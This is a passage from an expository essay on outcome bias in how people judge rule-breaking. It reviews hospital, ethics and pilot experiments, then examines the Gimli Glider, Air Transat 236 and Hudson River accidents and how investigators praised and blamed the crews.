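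### From vignettes to real inquiries

Vignettes are good for testing whether an outcome changes the rating of a decision, because the decision stays the same while the ending changes. This is hard to test with records of real accidents. Real departures from procedure that ended badly were probably riskier, on average, than those that ended well, so a researcher who found harsher verdicts on the failures could not tell how much of the harshness was deserved.

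Vignette experiments cannot show how large the effect would be in a real inquiry. Investigators may spend months on a case, interview the people involved and argue with one another about their findings, which could reduce the influence of the outcome. But they usually have to estimate the odds themselves, so hindsight bias can add to outcome bias. Meeting bereaved families, rather than reading one sentence about a death, could also increase the outcome's influence.

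A fall of one point on a seven-point rating scale does not correspond to any particular chance of losing a licence or a job. The size of the effect also varies between vignette experiments. When the patient chose the heart operation, the gap in ratings between success and failure was more than three times as large in the replication as in the original, although the text was nearly the same.

Most of the decisions in these experiments also broke no rule. No protocol prohibited the bypass operation, and the man at the roulette wheel was free to gamble. The anaesthesiologists judged whether care was appropriate, which is a broader question than whether it followed a written procedure. The Dutch residents overlooked a diagnosis, but the experimenters did not present this as a deliberate departure from an instruction.

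An older experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, which Baron and Hershey describe, involves an act more like one a hospital procedure might prohibit. Nurses read about a colleague who left a patient's bed railing down. Whether the patient fell affected how responsible they thought the colleague was and how probable they thought a fall had been. Baron and Hershey point out that the fall might have revealed to the nurses something the colleague already knew, such as whether the patient was alert, so the experiment cannot establish bias.

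When an operator breaks a rule, judges can criticise the breach whatever the outcome, so the outcome might affect their ratings less. It might affect them more if judges would overlook a harmless breach but insist on the rule once someone had been hurt.

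## Experiments on rule-breaking, blame and discipline

When an operator breaks a rule, a judge can react to the breach, the result, or both. Researchers can separate these reactions by varying conduct and outcome in the same experiment, as Parker and Lawton (2000) did in *Judging the use of clinical protocols by fellow professionals* with 310 doctors, nurses and midwives from three hospitals.

### Hospital staff and a colleague's breach of protocol

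Each participant read nine short accounts of a colleague's behaviour. In three the colleague followed a clinical protocol, in three they deliberately broke one, and in three they improvised where no protocol existed. Each kind of behaviour appeared once with a good outcome for the patient, once with a poor one (avoidable discomfort) and once with a bad one (longer and more serious discomfort, but never death). Participants judged how appropriate the behaviour was and how likely they would be to report the colleague to a senior member of staff. According to the catalogue entry for the data at HERC, a health economics centre in Oxford, participants also rated the risk and how likely they would be to challenge the colleague.

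In one account, a nurse is preparing to give a patient back her own blood after an operation. The protocol requires two staff members to check the details. The nurse's colleagues are all busy with an emergency, so she checks the blood carefully by herself. In the version with a bad outcome, the patient receives blood of another type and needs emergency treatment.

Doctors judged violations less severely than nurses or midwives did. Midwives disapproved of violations even when the patient did well. The three professions differed in a similar way in how likely they said they would be to report the colleague. *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system* (Lawton and Parker, 2002) gives the average reporting ratings from what appears to be the same survey, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

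| Who judged, and what the colleague did | Good outcome | Poor outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: followed the protocol | 1.37 | 1.71 | 2.05 |
| Doctors: improvised, no protocol | 1.64 | 1.95 | 2.12 |
| Doctors: broke the protocol | 2.10 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Nurses: followed the protocol | 1.85 | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Nurses: improvised, no protocol | 1.83 | 2.54 | 3.20 |
| Nurses: broke the protocol | 3.15 | 3.74 | 4.15 |
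| Midwives: followed the protocol | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.43 |
| Midwives: improvised, no protocol | 1.96 | 2.40 | 3.01 |
| Midwives: broke the protocol | 3.29 | 3.57 | 3.85 |

Worse outcomes raised the ratings in every row, but breaking a protocol raised them more on average. With the three professions weighted equally, a bad outcome added about 0.9 points compared with a good one, while breaking a protocol added about 1.3 points compared with following it. Midwives were more likely to report a colleague who broke a protocol and got a good result (3.29) than one who followed it and got a bad result (2.43). Nurses showed the same pattern (3.15 against 2.57), and doctors rated the two almost equally (2.10 against 2.05).

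These results limit the claim that success excuses a departure from procedure. Nurses and midwives were less inclined to report a violation when the outcome was good, but their average willingness to report it stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Someone who judged only by results would have reported a colleague who followed the protocol but had a bad outcome, rather than one who broke it and had a good outcome.

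The effect of the outcome did not clearly depend on whether the colleague had broken a rule. For a violation, a bad outcome rather than a good one added 0.87 points among doctors, 1.00 among nurses and 0.56 among midwives. For compliance, it added 0.68, 0.72 and 1.19. Lawton and Parker found no significant interaction between conduct and outcome, so the differences between violation and compliance could easily be due to chance. Colleagues who had followed the protocol were also more likely to be reported if the patient suffered.

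Staff may report an incident without meaning to accuse anyone. A midwife might report harm that followed from obeying a protocol because she thinks the protocol needs changing, and Lawton and Parker worry that staff report too few such cases. A doctor might also disapprove of a colleague's conduct and tell nobody. Lawton and Parker suggest that many doctors see protocols as a threat to their autonomy, or that reporting a colleague is taboo in the profession. The judgements of appropriateness are better evidence of disapproval, and they differ between the professions in the same direction as reporting does.

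Some of the outcome effect may also be reasonable. If the nurse gives the patient the wrong blood after checking it "carefully", a reader has grounds to doubt that the check was careful. In another account, an anaesthetist relies on an assistant's equipment checks, although the protocol requires the anaesthetist to check everything at the start of the shift. The ventilator and its alarm then fail during surgery. The reader already knows that the anaesthetist made no checks, and so learns little more about the anaesthetist's conduct from the failure.

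The midwives may have disapproved because they thought breaking a protocol was wrong in itself, or because they judged the risk correctly and did not let a lucky result change their minds. A second person checking the blood can catch a mistake that the first person missed, which is a good reason for the rule whether or not a mistake occurs. In both violations described here, the colleague omitted a safety check, and neither account shows that omitting it was safer for the patient. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to add a violation that was clearly the better choice. Midwives who cared only about risk would approve of it, whatever happened to the patient.

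The participants had volunteered for a survey about risk in their own hospitals, so they may have taken protocols more seriously than their colleagues did. The sample also included only 73 doctors.

### Harm, responsibility and punishment

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested whether the harm to the patient affects decisions about whether to investigate a hospital incident, whom to hold responsible and what to do next. They recruited 212 people through the social network X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation.

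Each participant read about three hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation into each. One incident led to little or no harm, one to severe harm and one to death. The researchers varied which incident had which outcome, so no participant saw the same incident twice. This prevented people from repeating an earlier answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had done.

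| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability of the incident (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen | 42 | 45 | 67 |
| Participants who chose at least one | 40 | 41 | 62 |

Participants rated staff about a quarter of a point more responsible when the patient died than when the harm was low, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences between groups of participants were larger. Members of the public rated staff 0.85 points more responsible than clinical experts did. People who had been victims of a patient-safety incident, or had a close relative who had, gave ratings about half a point higher than people with no such experience. The choice of reviewer might therefore affect how an accused nurse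 is judged more than the severity of the harm does.

Participants did not think the fatal incidents were any easier to avoid than the non-fatal ones. Hindsight bias should have made a death look more preventable, so it does not easily explain the extra responsibility. But participants rated avoidability at about 4 out of 5 in every version, and Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight may have raised all of these ratings. They could not test this because every participant knew there had been an incident before judging the staff's actions.

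For each incident, participants could choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. They chose 60% more punitive recommendations after a death than after little or no harm. Nearly all of the increase came from the fatal cases, since participants chose only three more after severe harm than after little or no harm. Even after a death, punitive recommendations made up only 8% of those chosen, and about seven in ten participants chose none. An overall score measured how far the recommendations targeted the system rather than individuals. It fell slightly as harm increased, but not by a statistically significant amount.

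Lea and colleagues conclude that these effects were weaker in people with safety expertise. Their figures better support the claim that experts blamed staff less whatever the outcome. The share of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 14.6% after low harm to 24.4% after a death, an increase of about 10 percentage points, compared with 9 among the public and 13 among healthcare staff. The increase among experts amounted to only four more people, so the comparison is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that expertise made people less sensitive to the outcome.

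The largest effect was on how important people thought it was to investigate. The events before the harm were identical in each version, so an investigator could learn much the same from any of them. Lea and colleagues argue that even small effects could build up when many people make several decisions during a case. For example, if a death made a hospital 20% more likely to investigate, the investigator 20% more likely to then hold a member of staff responsible, and the hospital 20% more likely to then discipline that person, the overall chance of discipline would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

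Lea and colleagues present the three cases as patient-safety incidents and do not describe the acts as deliberate departures from procedure. A nurse can give the wrong dose by misreading a label, without choosing to break a rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence about blame for incidents in general than about blame for deliberate departures. It also compares degrees of harm, as Caplan's experiment with anaesthesiologists did, and has no version in which the staff's actions turned out well.

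### Ethical breaches and near misses

*No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, reports six studies of ethically questionable behaviour, which is closer to rule-breaking than an accidental overdose is. Participants condemned the same behaviour more strongly, considered it more blameworthy and wanted to punish it more harshly when it led to a bad result than when it led to a good one, even if chance determined the result. They did so even for behaviour they had found acceptable before they knew its consequences.

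An outcome determined by chance, like the roulette wheel result in Baron and Hershey's experiment, cannot show what the person knew. In related work, Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that such outcomes still affected how ethical people thought a decision was, especially when they could identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, which used an analysis registered in advance, did not reproduce the result. This is a reason not to assume that the effect will appear in every setting, though it does not refute the six earlier studies.

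Managers might make the same mistake when they appraise staff. *Assessing ethical behavior* describes two experiments, one with undergraduate business students and the other with MBA students who also worked full time. Participants read about an employee and rated the employee's conduct on a scale like those used in performance appraisals. The employee's results influenced how ethical participants thought the conduct was. Good results might therefore raise ratings for conduct even when a company asks its managers to rate the two separately.

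Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

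A near miss is often a warning, so this leniency can be a mistake. In the earlier example, sound departures fail 4% of the time and unsound ones 12%. Suppose that sound departures end in a near miss 8% of the time and unsound ones 24%, and that half of all departures are sound.

| Result | Sound departures | Unsound departures | Chance the departure was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 4% | 12% | 25% |
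| Near miss | 8% | 24% | 25% |
| Success with no near miss | 88% | 64% | 58% |

With these invented figures, a near miss is as strong a sign of an unsound departure as a failure is. A reviewer who treats the near miss as a success ignores that sign and may think better of the operator when the evidence supports thinking worse. A near miss could be less informative in other cases, for example if everyone already knew how large the risk was and the near miss only made it more vivid.

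In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not calculated the risk to be lower. This may explain the drift that Dekker describes, in which each small departure that succeeds makes the next one easier. For example, a crew that lands with very little fuel may remember the safe landing better than how little fuel was left.

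### Pilots judging other pilots

Aviation is a good setting for testing these effects because pilots understand both the rules and the pressures on a colleague who departs from them. Visual flight rules, for example, require a pilot to stay clear of cloud and keep enough visibility to steer by sight. A pilot who continues into bad weather can break these rules without planning to. In *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather‐Related Decision Making* (Walmsley and Gilbey, 2016), pilots who fly under these rules judged another pilot's weather decision more favourably when the flight ended well.

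The interpretation of the pilots' reasoning is open to dispute. Perezgonzalez (2016), in *Sorry to say, but pilots' decisions were not irrational*, objected to a popular account of the research that presented pilots as irrational. The more favourable ratings may be partly reasonable, since a safe landing may suggest that the cloud was higher than forecast and that the pilot could see this from the cockpit.

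A later study in the same journal also found that pilots rated decisions lower after a poor result, according to *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024). *Useful research on hidden biases in the cockpit*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, describes four scenarios that appear to come from this study. A crew carries minimum fuel because it expects clear weather, flies above clouds to save fuel, continues an approach although the radar shows heavy rain, or lands in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions. Each flight either ends without trouble or runs into a problem, such as a go-around (an abandoned landing) or a runway overrun.

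The fuel scenario is a particularly clean test because the weather that causes the go-around is unanticipated. In the heavy-rain scenario, the crew had a radar warning, and a reader might infer from a dangerous downdraught that the warning was stronger than the account suggests. Some airlines might also prohibit an approach in heavy rain, whereas a crew with minimum fuel may have complied with every rule.

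The outcome affected how pilots rated the quality of each decision, how risky it seemed and how likely they would be to do the same. The last rating is the most important for safety, because a pilot who hears only about a colleague's success may be more willing to copy the departure. But pilots may act differently in the air than they say they would in a questionnaire. In PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, Walmsley advises similar caution about a follow-up study of close calls, whose participants mainly flew small aircraft and had limited experience. He also thinks the biases are unlikely to cause an accident by themselves.

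### Whether the verdict reverses or only shifts

Most of these experiments show that people judge the same act somewhat more harshly after a bad result, not that they praise a departure when it works and punish it when it fails. People who rate an act "less ethical" in one version may consider it unethical in both, and nurses would not commend a violation that they are less likely to report after a good result.

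In the hospital survey, doctors' average likelihood of reporting a violation was just below the midpoint of the scale even when the outcome was bad, while the averages for nurses and midwives were above it even when the outcome was good. An average crossed the midpoint between good and bad outcomes only for improvisation without a protocol, rising from 1.83 to 3.20 among nurses and from 1.96 to 3.01 among midwives. A written rule may give people a fixed standard to judge by, which they lack when a colleague improvises, but this is a guess because the interaction between conduct and outcome was not significant.

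In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 29% of participants chose a punitive recommendation when they read about a death, compared with 19% when they read about little or no harm. Most people would have made the same decision about punishment either way, but the death may have changed the decision of roughly one in ten. The true number could be higher if some people became harsher and others more lenient, because those changes would partly cancel out in the average.

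A small shift in how serious a departure seems can have large consequences when an organisation has to decide whether to discipline an operator. Suppose reviewers rate the seriousness of a departure, and each recommends discipline if their rating is above 4. Their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and a bad outcome raises every rating by one point.

| Average rating after a good outcome | Recommend discipline after a good outcome | Recommend discipline after a bad outcome |
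|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 3.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 5.5 | 93% | 99% |

The outcome reverses the majority's verdict only in the borderline case. A departure that almost everyone considers trivial, or almost everyone considers reckless, gets the same majority verdict whatever the outcome. This may help explain why the outcome seems decisive in some famous cases and irrelevant in others. It also means a hospital or airline cannot tell from the average shift alone how often outcomes change its disciplinary decisions. It would also need to know how many of its cases are borderline.

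Researchers have much less evidence about praise than about blame. The hospital surveys included questions about reporting, responsibility and punishment, but none about whether a colleague deserved thanks or a promotion. High ratings of decision quality are not a measure of praise either, because someone can think a decision was good without wanting to reward it. The closest evidence comes from auditing, where Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart found in 2016 that supervisors rewarded sceptical junior staff whose extra work uncovered a misstatement and penalised those whose extra work found nothing. However, scepticism is part of an auditor's job, so the junior staff were not breaking a rule.

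The experiments on violations may also have missed praise because of the scenarios they used. When the nurse checks the blood by herself and it turns out to be the right type, the patient is no better off than if two people had checked it, so observers have little reason to praise her. Observers who admire a pilot or plant operator for a departure usually believe that following the procedure would have ended in disaster. An experiment could test this explanation by comparing a departure that did no damage with one that saved lives, and asking participants to choose between a commendation, no action and discipline.

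## Airline crews who were both praised and blamed

Few experiments have examined praise for departures from procedure, but some airline pilots have received awards for flights that also brought them discipline or official criticism. Such a case can show that a good outcome makes people treat a rule-breaker as a hero only if the same act drew both the praise and the blame. Accident reports are usually detailed enough to check whether it did.

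### Air Canada 143: flying without fuel gauges

On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton, after a stop in Ottawa. Captain Robert Pearson and First Officer Maurice Quintal glided it to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and none of the 69 people on board was seriously injured. A Manitoba judge, George Lockwood, then led a public inquiry that sat for 65 days and heard 121 witnesses. The two essential facts, according to Lockwood's *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985), are that the aircraft left both Montreal and Ottawa without working fuel gauges and with too little fuel.

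The minimum equipment list sets out what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft takes off, and on what conditions. It required at least two of the three fuel gauges to work. A separate item allowed one of the two channels in the processor that ran the gauges to be out of order, provided that someone confirmed the fuel load with measuring sticks under the wings.

The day before the accident, a technician in Edmonton had found all three gauges blank. He got them working again by switching off one channel at its circuit breaker, which he marked with tape. The aircraft then flew to Montreal in compliance with the list. Lockwood (1985) reports in *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* that a technician in Montreal, Jean Ouellet, could not make sense of the log entry, so he reset the breaker to run a test, and the gauges went blank. Then the fueller arrived, and Ouellet forgot to switch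 the channel off again.

Pearson had talked briefly with the incoming captain near the parking lot, and afterwards believed that the aircraft had been flying without gauges for at least a day and a half. In the cockpit he found blank gauges, a taped breaker and a log entry about blank gauges, which all fitted this belief. He read the equipment list and saw that it prohibited the flight, but he thought the airline's maintenance centre had a fuller list and could overrule the one on board. He said it had done so before in his career. He testified that a technician had told him the centre had cleared the aircraft. Both technicians denied saying so, and Lockwood made no finding on who was right.

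Lockwood accepted that Pearson honestly thought the flight was legal. He called this opinion "to a certain extent understandable" but said it could not be justified in any circumstances. In his view, the pilots and technicians should have known without opening a manual that flying with blank gauges was unsafe, even if they thought another crew had just done it.

This reasoning would hold even if nobody had miscalculated the fuel and the aircraft had not run out. If Pearson had refused to fly, the passengers would have faced a delay, so departing from the list was unsound because it added risk without improving safety. Lockwood knew how the flight had ended, though, and nobody can tell whether he would have been as strict if it had reached Edmonton. Pearson is also an awkward example of a rule-breaker, because he thought someone with the authority to waive the rule had done so.

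### The fuel calculation

Without gauges, the pilots and technicians had to work out the fuel load by hand. The measuring sticks gave the fuel's depth in centimetres, and a table on board converted that to litres. Someone then had to convert litres to kilograms. The fueller supplied a factor of 1.77, which converts litres to pounds and was correct for the rest of Air Canada's fleet. The 767 was the airline's first aircraft type to use kilograms, which required a factor of about 0.8. The flight plan required at least 22,300 kilograms. Lockwood reconstructed the probable calculation and set out the correct one.

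| Step | As probably calculated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kilograms" (really pounds) | 6,180 kilograms |
| Weight of fuel to add | 8,703 "kilograms" | 16,120 kilograms |
| Volume of fuel to add | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

The crew ordered 5,000 litres of fuel, a quarter of what they needed to add. The aircraft left Montreal with about 10,200 kilograms on board, 46% of the minimum.

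Pearson had the fuel measured again in Ottawa. The sticks showed 11,430 litres, the fueller supplied a factor of 1.78, and Pearson arrived at just over 20,000, about what he expected. This second check used the same kind of factor as the first, so it could not reveal the mistake. A working gauge would have displayed kilograms directly and could have revealed it.

This was a mistake in arithmetic more than a departure from procedure. Lockwood held both the pilots and the ground staff responsible, but also found that Air Canada had failed to assign the calculation clearly to anyone. Neither group had been trained to do it. The pilots' operations manual contained the right formula and the right factor, so they could have found the answer if they had looked.

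Other people's actions that day are useful evidence of how easy the mistake was to make, because they acted before anyone knew about the accident. In Montreal, two technicians worked on the calculation with the two pilots, and nobody corrected it. One of the technicians in Ottawa did not know how to convert litres to kilograms either. But in Edmonton that morning, the fueller and the captain had both used the right conversion factor. Evidently, competent people could get this calculation wrong, although a competent pilot was also capable of getting it right.

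Testimony about what people were thinking is harder to assess. Ouellet told the inquiry he had an idea that the result needed dividing by about two to give kilograms, but left the others to finish. If he did think so at the time, someone in the cockpit was close to catching the error. But he testified after everyone knew about the missing division, so hindsight may have made the idea clearer in his memory than it was at the time.

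### The glide and the verdicts on the crew

The first warning of low fuel pressure came shortly after 8 p.m. at 41,000 feet. Within minutes both engines had stopped and the electronic instruments had gone blank. The aircraft was then 65 miles from Winnipeg and 45 miles from Gimli. According to *The Gimli Glider*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, nobody had calculated how a 767 would glide, so Pearson had to estimate the best speed. The emergency section of the manual did not explain how to let the landing gear drop under its own weight, and Quintal tried an alternate switch on his own initiative. Two miles from the runway they were still too high. Pearson, an experienced glider pilot, put the airliner into a sideslip, flying partly sideways to lose height without gaining speed. He touched down within 800 feet of the start of the runway.

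The crew were also lucky. The nose wheel did not lock, so the nose scraped along the concrete and slowed the aircraft before it could reach the drag racers and their families camped beyond the far end of the racing strip. Lockwood thought this had averted a disaster. Quintal was right to try to lock the wheel, even though his failure turned out to be fortunate.

Air Canada disciplined both pilots but withdrew the measures after a union grievance, according to the Canadian Press story *Pilot who glided 767 to miraculous Gimli landing returns to scene* (Lambert, 2008). Lockwood recounts that in a 1984 interim report he found errors of judgement that could have supported a prosecution but advised against one, and the transport minister agreed. In 1985 the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, the world air-sports body, gave Pearson and Quintal its first Diploma for Outstanding Airmanship.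 AOPA writes that no punitive action resulted, which is true of prosecution but leaves out the airline's discipline.

The criticism concerned the decision to fly and the fuel calculation, whereas the diploma was for airmanship, so someone could consistently think Pearson deserved both a penalty and the diploma. The case therefore does not show the same departure being judged in two ways. The sideslip was also not much of a departure, since there was little written guidance for it to contradict.

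Opinion of the crew also softened after the accident, although the outcome stayed the same. According to AOPA, Air Canada at first blamed the two pilots and two mechanics, but the inquiry later spread the responsibility much more widely. Lockwood's inquiry had found unclear manuals, missing training and poor communication at every level of the company. This new evidence explains the change better than outcome bias does.

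In his report's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety*, Lockwood called the accident an indictment of the training for the new aircraft. Air Canada had already introduced charts that converted stick readings directly to kilograms. It had also begun requiring pilots and ground staff to calculate the fuel load independently and compare their results. If the charts were right, this would have given Pearson the kind of second check he thought he was getting in Ottawa.

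### Air Transat 236: the leak and the glide

On 24 August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 carrying 306 people from Toronto to Lisbon began to leak fuel from its right engine over the Atlantic. The leak began 3 hours 46 minutes into the flight, and the crew started to divert 67 minutes later, according to *Airbus A330-243*, a page by the American aviation regulator, the FAA. The main times come from GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report by Portugal's accident investigators. The crew noticed a fuel imbalance at 05:33 and turned towards Lajes in the Azores at 05:45. They reported the right engine's failure at 06:13 and the left engine's at 06:26. Captain Robert Piché landed at Lajes at 06:45, and 18 people were injured in the evacuation.

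To correct the imbalance, the crew had opened a valve so that fuel from the left wing could feed the right engine. They did this from memory, without using the imbalance checklist, which warned pilots not to do it if they suspected a leak. Once the valve was open, fuel from the left wing could also escape. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-243 C-GITS* reproduces the investigators' finding that the failure to carry out the separate fuel-leak procedure was "the key factor that led to the fuel exhaustion".

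The crew's position was harder than that finding suggests. The aircraft gave no clear warning of a leak, as AVweb reported, and the pilots had never dealt with one in training or service. But the investigators also found several other indications of a large fuel loss. Their analysis of the crew's decisions has sections on framing bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Pearson's reading of the taped breaker and the log entry is a good example of confirmation bias.

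Dekker's double bind does not excuse the omission. The engines were still running, and the checklist contained a warning about the action the crew was about to take. Reading it would probably have taken a minute or two. As with the blank gauges, omitting the safety check gave them no advantage that could justify the risk.

FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators* reports that Portuguese investigators praised the crew's flying skill but criticised sloppy procedures that had made the leak harder to discover. AVweb reported that the investigators credited Piché's skill with saving everyone on board. The Quebec government awarded him a medal, and he continued to work for Air Transat.

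Yet the landing that investigators praised did not depart from procedure. *Air Transat Airbus A330 342 C-GITS Flight TSC236*, an entry on an accident website, reports that the crew completed the checklist for losing all engines and flew an engines-out descent before landing. Investigators criticised the crew for something they did without a checklist.

The same entry gives enough detail to estimate how close the flight came to ending in the sea. The aircraft was at about 34,500 feet and 65 nautical miles from Lajes when the crew reported the second failure. It was still at roughly 13,000 feet when it was about 8 miles from the runway, and Piché had to fly a full circle and several S-turns to lose height. Before those turns, it had covered about 57 miles while descending 21,500 feet. At the same rate, the remaining 13,000 feet would have carried it another 34 miles or so, about 26 more than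 it needed. Between the two engine failures it had been covering about six and a half miles a minute, so if the left engine had stopped four minutes earlier, the aircraft would probably not have reached the runway.

This rough estimate ignores wind and the height needed to line up for landing, so the real margin was probably smaller. A slightly faster leak could have used it up without the crew doing anything differently. Piché's skill and the seriousness of the valve error would have been the same, but the aircraft would have ditched in the Atlantic at night with 306 people on board.

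The investigators identified a serious error although nobody had died, so they do not seem to have been as lenient as Dillon and Tinsley's participants were about near misses. The public may have been more forgiving, but a medal for the captain does not prove that anyone approved of how he handled the leak. *Dead-Stick Night Landing*, from the pilots' association AOPA, cites the flight as an example of how flying skill can rescue a disastrous situation "even if it was self-induced".

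### US Airways 1549: when the checklist does not fit

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the crew's choices in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds and Subsequent Ditching on the Hudson River* (2010).

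The designers of the airline's checklist for a dual-engine failure had assumed that the engines would fail above 20,000 feet. The geese struck below 3,000 feet, and the crew had time for only about a third of the items. Sullenberger almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although this step came later in the checklist. The Board found that this improved the outcome because the aircraft kept its electrical power and the automatic protections that help prevent a stall.

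In this case, investigators praised the captain's departure from the written order. Aviation law also allows captains to depart from rules as far as an emergency requires, so he was unlikely to be punished for it. His reason would have been good even if the landing had failed, because starting the unit early had almost no downside, and waiting for the checklist might have meant never starting it.

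The crew never reached the instruction to press the ditching button, which closes openings in the lower fuselage. The omission probably made little difference, because the impact tore open the aircraft's underside near the tail. The Board attributed the omission mainly to a checklist that was too long for a low-altitude emergency. If the cabin had flooded faster and passengers had drowned, the same omission might have looked much more like the crew's fault.

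The investigators also tested whether Sullenberger should have turned back, by having pilots in a simulator try to reach a runway at LaGuardia or nearby Teterboro. Pilots who turned immediately after losing thrust landed successfully in eight of the 15 runs that produced usable data. One further attempt, to return to LaGuardia, failed when the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise what had happened and decide what to do.

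The immediate turns in the simulator relied on hindsight. The investigators had briefed the pilots on the manoeuvre, so the pilots knew that both engines were about to fail and what to do next. Sullenberger first had to find out how much thrust he had left. A critic who cites the eight successes as proof that he could have returned is judging him by information he did not yet have.

The single delayed run is weak evidence by itself. Even if the delay had no effect and the true success rate was still 53%, one attempt would fail 47% of the time. The physical argument is stronger. An aircraft without thrust loses height during those 35 seconds and cannot regain it. Several more delayed runs would have shown how much this loss affected the success rate.

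Sullenberger's choice could be sound even if an immediate return would have worked more often than not. Suppose a return had a 53% chance of success, and that success would save everyone on board and failure would kill them all. Landing on the river would then be the better choice if more than 53% of those on board could be expected to survive it. A failed return would also have endangered people on the ground in a crowded city. Sullenberger had no such figures, but he could see that the river was long, open and within reach, and that he might not reach a runway. The Board concluded that ditching had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

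The investigators credited some of what went well to factors other than the crew's actions. For example, the aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, including slides that doubled as rafts, although this flight did not require it. They praised Sullenberger's decision to ditch but found that he had difficulty maintaining his intended speed during the final approach, which contributed to the fuselage damage. They attributed much of this difficulty to workload, stress and a lack of suitable training.

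### What a matched pair would need

The table lists the main acts on each flight, since a verdict on a whole crew can hide what it was for.

| Act | Relation to procedure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada 143: taking off with blank gauges | Prohibited, though the captain thought he had permission | Lockwood called it unjustifiable |
| Air Canada 143: miscalculating the fuel | A mistake in a task nobody clearly owned | Lockwood blamed the pilots, ground staff and airline |
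| Air Canada 143: gliding to Gimli | Little written guidance | Diploma for airmanship |
| Air Transat 236: feeding fuel towards the leak | Skipped the checklist and the leak procedure | Investigators found a key error |
| Air Transat 236: gliding to Lajes | Crew completed the all-engines checklist | Praise from investigators |
| US Airways 1549: starting the power unit early | Out of checklist order | Praise from investigators |
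| US Airways 1549: ditching rather than turning back | A judgement for the captain | Investigators supported it |

Officials did not praise any of these acts because it succeeded and also blame the same act because it failed. The early start of the power unit comes closest to the popular story, since it departed from procedure, worked, and won approval. A full comparison would need a second crew that started the unit early for the same reason, crashed, and was criticized for the early start.

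In a proper matched pair, two crews would do the same thing under the same rule, with the same information, training, alternatives and risks, and only chance would make their results differ. If one crew had seen an extra warning light, it might be fair to judge that crew more harshly. An approach in a strong crosswind is also a different decision from the same approach in calm air, because the risks differ even if both crews broke the same rule.

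To isolate the effect of the outcome, the same kind of judge would also have to assess both crews for the same purpose, with records of similar quality. An airline considering discipline, an inquiry looking for causes and a federation awarding a diploma have different purposes, so they can disagree without any of them being biased. They may also have different evidence and interests. Air Canada, for example, disciplined its pilots before a public inquiry had examined the airline's own failings.

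Of these flights, the two take-offs of Air Canada 143 come closest to a matched pair. Pearson and Quintal left Montreal with blank gauges and a false fuel figure, and landed in Ottawa without incident. They then left Ottawa in the same aircraft with the same two problems, and ran out of fuel. The second leg was much riskier because it was longer, but the crew did not know this, since they believed before both take-offs that they had enough fuel to reach Edmonton. Lockwood condemned both take-offs, as someone judging conduct should. But he examined the first only because the second went wrong, so he never had to judge the uneventful flight by itself.

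Famous flights cannot show how often airlines punish or excuse departures from procedure, because a flight usually becomes famous only if something dramatic happens. If Pearson had happened to load enough fuel, he might have flown to Edmonton with blank gauges, and his departure from procedure might have been recorded only in a maintenance log. A researcher who collected only stories of heroic or disgraced captains would miss all uneventful flights like that, including those after which an airline quietly disciplined the crew.

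Airlines could find better comparisons in their own records. Lockwood recommended that Air Canada review incidents continuously, and noted that the airline already had equipment for playing back flight data. If an airline used such data to find fifty landings in which crews had continued an approach that the manual told them to abandon, and one of the fifty ended off the runway, it could compare how it treated that crew and the other forty-nine. It would first have to check that the one crew had not been flying faster, or in worse weather, than the others.

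## Nuclear plant operators and verdicts that later changed

Two incidents at American nuclear plants, in 1977 and 1979, are closer to a matched pair than any of these flights. At both plants, the same kind of valve stuck open and the crew made the same mistake, but only the 1979 incident wrecked the reactor.

Both plants had pressurised-water reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. Pumps drive water past the hot fuel at high pressure, and the water carries the heat to two steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, keeps the reactor's pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve on the tank opens. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling.

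### Three Mile Island and its forerunner

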